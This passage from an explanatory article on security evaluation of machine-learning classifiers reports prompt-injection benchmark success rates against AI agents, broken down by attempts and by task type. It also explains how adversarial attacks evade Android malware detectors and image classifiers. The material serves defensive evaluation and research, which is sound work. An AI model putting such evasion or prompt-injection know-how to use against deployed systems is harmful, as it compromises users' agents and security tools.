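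That median leaves out three of the eight judges, whose curves hardly rose. A breakpoint also does not show how high a curve goes. One judge's false confirmations rose by 22 percentage points and another's by 84, but their breakpoints were close, at 60% and 50%. The areas under their curves, 0.09 and 0.37, distinguish them much better. All eight judges were fairly small models with public weights, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models. The attacker also chose from a fixed list of texts, and a better search could only raise the curves.

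### Reading a system card as a curve

Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, contains results from Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark at three attack strengths:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
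| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Subtracting each figure from 100% gives a security evaluation curve, which for Fable 5.1 falls from 99.9% to 99.0%. The number of attempts before the first success corresponds to the distance d(x) for an image, so the curve can never rise. The three curves do not cross, and Fable 5.1 is the most robust at every strength tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, as performing similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported.

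The overall figure combines uses with very different success rates. After 15 attempts, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. For an agent that works through a screen, the 4.1% is more relevant than the overall figure.

These rates also describe a system rather than a single model, because Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests passed about half of the coding runs to an older model, Opus 4.8. Across all tasks, attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs handled by Opus 4.8 and 4 of 5,471 handled by Fable 5.1. The single-attempt rate is therefore five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.02% to 0.16%, but it should be wider because many runs share a scenario or an attack.

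The most important limit is that the attacks were not adapted to Fable 5.1. Gray Swan collected them in public contests against other models and kept 1,804 that worked on several models. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in those contests, because the attacks are often tailored to the targets and work better on them. This makes the comparison fairer, but the benchmark then measures how well attacks transfer, which is a limited-knowledge test in the terms of the Cagliari procedure. Attackers who could adapt their attacks to Fable 5.1 might succeed more often, so the result is not an upper bound on the damage.

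Models from other developers did worse, with the best at 9.2% after 15 attempts and most between 24% and 53%, though the conditions differed somewhat. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, while Anthropic understands that the other models ran as their developers offer them, with or without extra safeguards. Qwen 3.8 was also not tested on the tasks that involve operating a screen, which were the hardest for Fable 5.1.

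### What independent attempts would predict

If every attempt succeeded with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

Older models provide a clearer test of this formula because attacks on them succeeded more often. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, also from a Gray Swan benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, without safeguards. The table compares the reported rates with the formula, using the unrounded 0.07% for Fable 5.1:

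| Model | Attempts | Reported | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The tests used different attacks, so the rows do not show how much the models improved. Within each row, the reported rate is at or below the prediction. Rounding the single-attempt rates cannot explain the gaps for Opus 5 and Fable 5. The reported and predicted rates agree for Fable 5.1, but five successes are too few to show a difference.

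The gaps probably arise mainly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If task i has success rate pᵢ, the average success rate after k attempts is the mean of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all tasks. This is never higher than the rate predicted from the average pᵢ, because extra attempts add nothing on tasks where an attack has already succeeded or never will.

A simple hypothetical case comes close to the Opus 4.5 figures. Suppose each attack attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the tasks and never succeeds on the other 37%. The overall success rates are then 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100. Other mixtures would also fit. If the remaining 37% are merely very hard to attack, for example, the rate will keep rising beyond 100 attempts. Three data points can't distinguish between these possibilities, so an evaluator shouldn't extend a curve past the largest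 number of attempts tested.

Attempts can also affect one another. A model that has resisted an attack once will often resist a near copy of it, which flattens the curve further. Blocking an account after repeated failures also flattens it. But attackers who see why an attempt failed can improve the next one, and their curve may then rise above the prediction that assumes independent attempts. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks leaves out this learning.

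For some attackers, the success rate of a single attempt matters more than the rest of the curve. As Anthropic explains, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. At a rate of 0.07%, such an email would compromise 0.7 agents on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if agents running the same model tend to respond alike, most of these emails will compromise no agents and an occasional one will compromise many.

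## Using the results to choose a design and decide on deployment

To choose between classifiers, a designer needs to know which attack strengths are plausible and how often attacks will happen. The choice was easy among the eight spam filters in the 2014 evaluation because they performed alike without an attack. More often, the more robust classifier is less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the designer has to decide whether its robustness is worth the lost accuracy.

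### Weighing robustness against ordinary accuracy

The designer first rules out attack strengths that attackers cannot reach or have no reason to use. Any candidate that does worse than another both without an attack and over the whole remaining range can then be dropped. For the others, suppose that attackers alter a share q of the inputs, with a budget of ε. The expected accuracy is

(1 − q)·ρ(0) + q·ρ(ε)

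Classifiers A and B from the ten-input example have ordinary accuracies of 90% and 80%. At a budget of 0.4, their robust accuracies are 40% and 80%. B is therefore right 80% of the time regardless of q, the share of inputs that attackers alter. A is right 85% of the time if q is 10% and 75% if q is 30%. The two are equally accurate when q is 20%. In general, if one classifier leads by c without an attack and the other leads by r under attack, they are equally accurate when q = c/(c + r).

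| Attackers' budget | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B | B is better if attackers alter more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 80% | 50% of inputs |
| 0.4 | 40% | 80% | 20% of inputs |
| 0.6 | 40% | 30% | Never |

This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If an error on an attacked input is five times as serious as an ordinary one, the break-even share at 0.4 falls from 20% to about 5%.

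Designers seldom know q, but a range may be enough. If q is between 1% and 10% and all errors are equally serious, A is the better choice throughout that range. However, q can depend on which classifier they choose, because one that is easy to evade gives attackers more reason to try.

The size of c also depends on which undefended classifier the designer uses as the reference. In one test in *VanillaBench*, on CIFAR-100, defended classifiers were on average 29.5 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended one. Compared with undefended classifiers of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss was 17.5 points. The right reference is the classifier the designer would otherwise deploy.

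### Hardening an Android malware detector

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, built this trade-off into the training of a detector. They started from Drebin, a linear SVM that detects Android malware using eight sets of features. Four come from the app's manifest file: hardware needs, permissions, components and the events the app responds to. The other four come from the compiled code: restricted system calls, permissions actually used, suspicious system calls and network addresses. Their data contained over a million features, and they kept the 10,000 that best separated malware from harmless apps.

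An attacker who changes K features of an app can lower its score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. That sum is at most K times the largest weight, so the attacker needs at least

score / largest absolute weight

changes to bring the score down to zero. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in Drebin's SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, the hardened version. If a malicious app scored 2.2 on both, one change might be enough to evade Drebin, but evading Sec-SVM would take at least five. Spreading the total weight evenly over all features makes the largest weight as small as possible.

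Sec-SVM is trained like an ordinary SVM, with a limit on every weight:

minimize ½ Σ wₖ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), subject to w_lb ≤ wₖ ≤ w_ub

Here f is the score, yᵢ is +1 for malware and −1 for harmless apps, and C sets how heavily training errors count. The algorithm takes a gradient step on a random batch of apps, moves any weight outside the limits back to the nearest limit, and repeats until the objective hardly changes.

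To set the limits, Demontis and colleagues tried nine combinations in cross-validation and kept the one with the highest value of

A + λS

A is the detection rate without an attack, at a threshold where the detector flags 1% of harmless apps. S is the average detection rate under perfect-knowledge attacks of increasing strength. The formula is equivalent to the expected accuracy above, with λ = q/(1 − q). They chose λ = 0.01, which amounts to assuming that about 1% of malware is adapted to the detector. At that setting, losing one percentage point of ordinary detection outweighs any gain in security smaller than 100 points, so security affects the choice mainly when detectors have nearly equal ordinary detection rates.

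The researchers trained the detectors on 30,000 apps and averaged the results over ten random splits. Without an attack, a third detector, which averaged 50 SVMs, caught over 96% of malware at the 1% setting, and Drebin and Sec-SVM caught slightly less. Disguising malware with a commercial tool that was not aimed at Drebin never pushed detection below 90%. Under a perfect-knowledge attack, Drebin's detection rate dropped to 60% after two features were changed, while Sec-SVM's dropped that far only after fifteen. The paper describes this as an improvement of about ten times, but the ratio of fifteen to two is 7.5.

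Sec-SVM also made the attack mostly remove features instead of adding them, because its training allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of harmlessness. Removing code features without breaking the app is harder than adding them. But with enough changes, malware could copy the feature vectors of harmless apps almost exactly, and then no learning algorithm could tell the two apart without different features.

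### What later tests found

The case for Sec-SVM assumed that changing many features is difficult. As described earlier, Pierazzi and colleagues made it easy by transplanting code from harmless apps, and evaded Sec-SVM with every app that their software could process. Their test also suggests a higher price for the hardening. Of 5,952 malicious apps, Drebin caught 90% before any attack and Sec-SVM 69%. They had tuned Sec-SVM to lose at most 2% of its AUC, so a small loss on that summary measure can hide a large one at the threshold in use. (The false positive rates of the two detectors may have differed, which would account for some of the gap.)

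*More Is Never Less* reached a similar result on newer apps. With full knowledge of the two detectors and up to 100 pieces of transplanted code per app, its attack evaded both every time. The same attack never evaded monotone detectors, whose score never falls when an attacker adds features, but most of these detectors performed much worse when not under attack.

Sec-SVM also competed in the 2025 Android contest, with attack budgets of up to 100 changes. Entrants had to keep false positives below 1% before their robustness counted, a sensible order for designers to follow too. The winner, *DeepTrust*, passes each app through a sequence of different neural networks, one of which determines the classification. It beat the next-best entry by up to 266% under feature-space attack. The paper attributes this to the attacker's step-by-step search becoming unpredictable. A search that fails for this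 reason may only mean that the attack was too weak, so a designer should want to see an adaptive attack on the whole sequence before relying on the result.

### What a proof adds

Attacks give an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy. A designer who needs a guarantee can also use a verification method, which gives a lower bound.

One simple method, interval bound propagation, takes a range of possible inputs and computes the range of values they can produce at each layer of the network. Suppose a tiny network computes u = x and v = x and then the score u − v + 1, where a positive score means the right label. The score is always 1. But if x can lie anywhere from 0 to 2, the method computes separate ranges of 0 to 2 for u and v, ignoring that they are equal. It therefore bounds the score only between −1 and 3, so the proof fails even though no attack exists. If the range of x is split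 into three equal parts, the lower bound on the score in each part is about 0.33, and the proof succeeds. Verifiers for real networks also split hard cases into easier ones, but in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network to make such proofs easier. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a verifier proved 65.08% of the test images robust, and the network still classified 68.39% correctly under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between the two figures. For the 3.3% of images that make up the difference, there is neither a proof nor a successful attack.

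The network had learned partly from a "teacher", an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The teacher did better under AutoAttack, at 72.41%, and its ordinary accuracy was 88.67%, compared with the network's 79.21%. But the verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. Although the teacher may well be more robust, a designer who has to guarantee a minimum level of robustness would have to choose the other network and accept a loss of 9.5 points in ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, the more usual budget, the loss is almost 20 points, and the guarantee covers only 35.84% of images.

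Bounds can also show that a ranking is unsettled. In a separate comparison at 2/255, the same training method produced a network with bounds of 65.20% and 68.38%, while a rival method's network had bounds of 59.80% and 69.97%. The rival's network looks better when attacked but has a weaker proven guarantee. Because the ranges overlap, either network could be more robust.

This kind of proof applies to one norm and one budget, whereas a monotone malware detector's guarantee covers any number of added features.

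### Testing again after updates and drift

A security evaluation describes one trained model. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, studied what happens when a designer replaces that model with a better one. They attacked each of seven defended CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench on 2,000 test images, with perturbations of up to 8/255. They counted robustness negative flips, which are images where the attack failed against the old classifier but succeeded against the new one.

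Even when the new classifier was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of the images went from robust to not robust. In one update, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net gain of 18 images, because 144 images became robust and 126 stopped being so. Some of these losses may come from the attack rather than the update, since an image would also be counted as a loss if the attack happened to fail on the old classifier but succeeded on the new one.

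Ordinary tests can miss much greater damage. For the same update, the team tried an existing method that fine-tunes the new classifier to avoid new mistakes on unaltered images. Ordinary error fell from 12.89% to 6.77%, but error under attack rose to 66.10%.

Angioni and colleagues' own method combines adversarial training with a penalty for departing from the old classifier's outputs on attacked images that the old classifier got right. In this update it cut the flips only from 6.30% to 6.00%, and in another they rose from 4% to 5%, so designers can't count on training alone to prevent them. Designers should compute new attacks against each version, as Angioni and colleagues did, rather than only replaying those saved from the old one, and compare the results input by input.

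Drift is a reason to retest a model even if it hasn't changed. In the app collection that *More Is Never Less* used, 85% of the distinct feature strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. Demontis and colleagues split their apps at random, and so did Pierazzi and colleagues, so neither study shows how robust a detector is to attacks on apps newer than its training data.

Software that automates security testing makes it easier to repeat. The Cagliari group released its Python library SecML as open source in August 2019, according to *secml* (2019). *secml* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes the library's evasion and poisoning attacks and its built-in functions that compute security evaluation curves. A newer library, SecML-Torch, tests deep networks written in the PyTorch framework and has its own attack implementations. PyPI's *SecML-Torch Library*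 page lists version 1.4.

### Unknown unknowns and reactive defence

An evaluator who is uncertain of the attacker's exact budget can test a range of budgets, but can't test a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. Biggio and Roli call such threats unknown unknowns. A security evaluation curve doesn't show that these attacks are missing from it.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) challenges the common view that proactive security is always superior. It proves, in a game-theoretic model, that a defender who learns from past attacks can compete with the best fixed proactive defence, provided the defender does not overreact to the latest attack. The attacker in the model knows the defender's strategy and need not be rational, and the defender needs no information about the attacker's incentives. This result is an argument for reacting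 to attacks as well as anticipating them. However, the defender has to survive the early attacks to learn from them. That risk may be acceptable for a spam filter, but much less so where a single failure is a disaster.

*More Is Never Less* offers some experimental evidence. It updated its detectors every month from January 2022 to December 2024, in most cases using a simulated analyst's labels for the 400 apps the detectors classified with the least confidence. The attacker modified all malware, and the analyst could receive modified apps to label. The table gives F1 scores for the last 30 months. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 100% for a perfect detector.

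| Detector | No attack | Attack stops once the app passes | Attack also tries to avoid the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Neural network without the monotone constraint | 48.1% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| MalSets, the monotone version | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% |

When the updates contained no modified apps, the attack evaded the unconstrained network 96.5% of the time. Training on modified apps cut this rate to 24.5% but did not help Drebin. With such updates, MalSets is only 1.7 points ahead under the simpler attack, and it loses 9.7 points when there is no attack. Its lead grows to 8.1 points if attackers also keep their apps from reaching the analyst. Whether the monotone constraint is worth the 9.7-point loss therefore depends partly on how well the operator can find and label attacks after deployment.

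In the simulation, the analyst never made a mistake and the attacker used the same method every month. Real labels can be wrong, and retraining on data from attackers gives them a chance to poison the training set. A monotone detector does not prevent this. An operator who relies on retraining should therefore include poisoning in the security evaluation.
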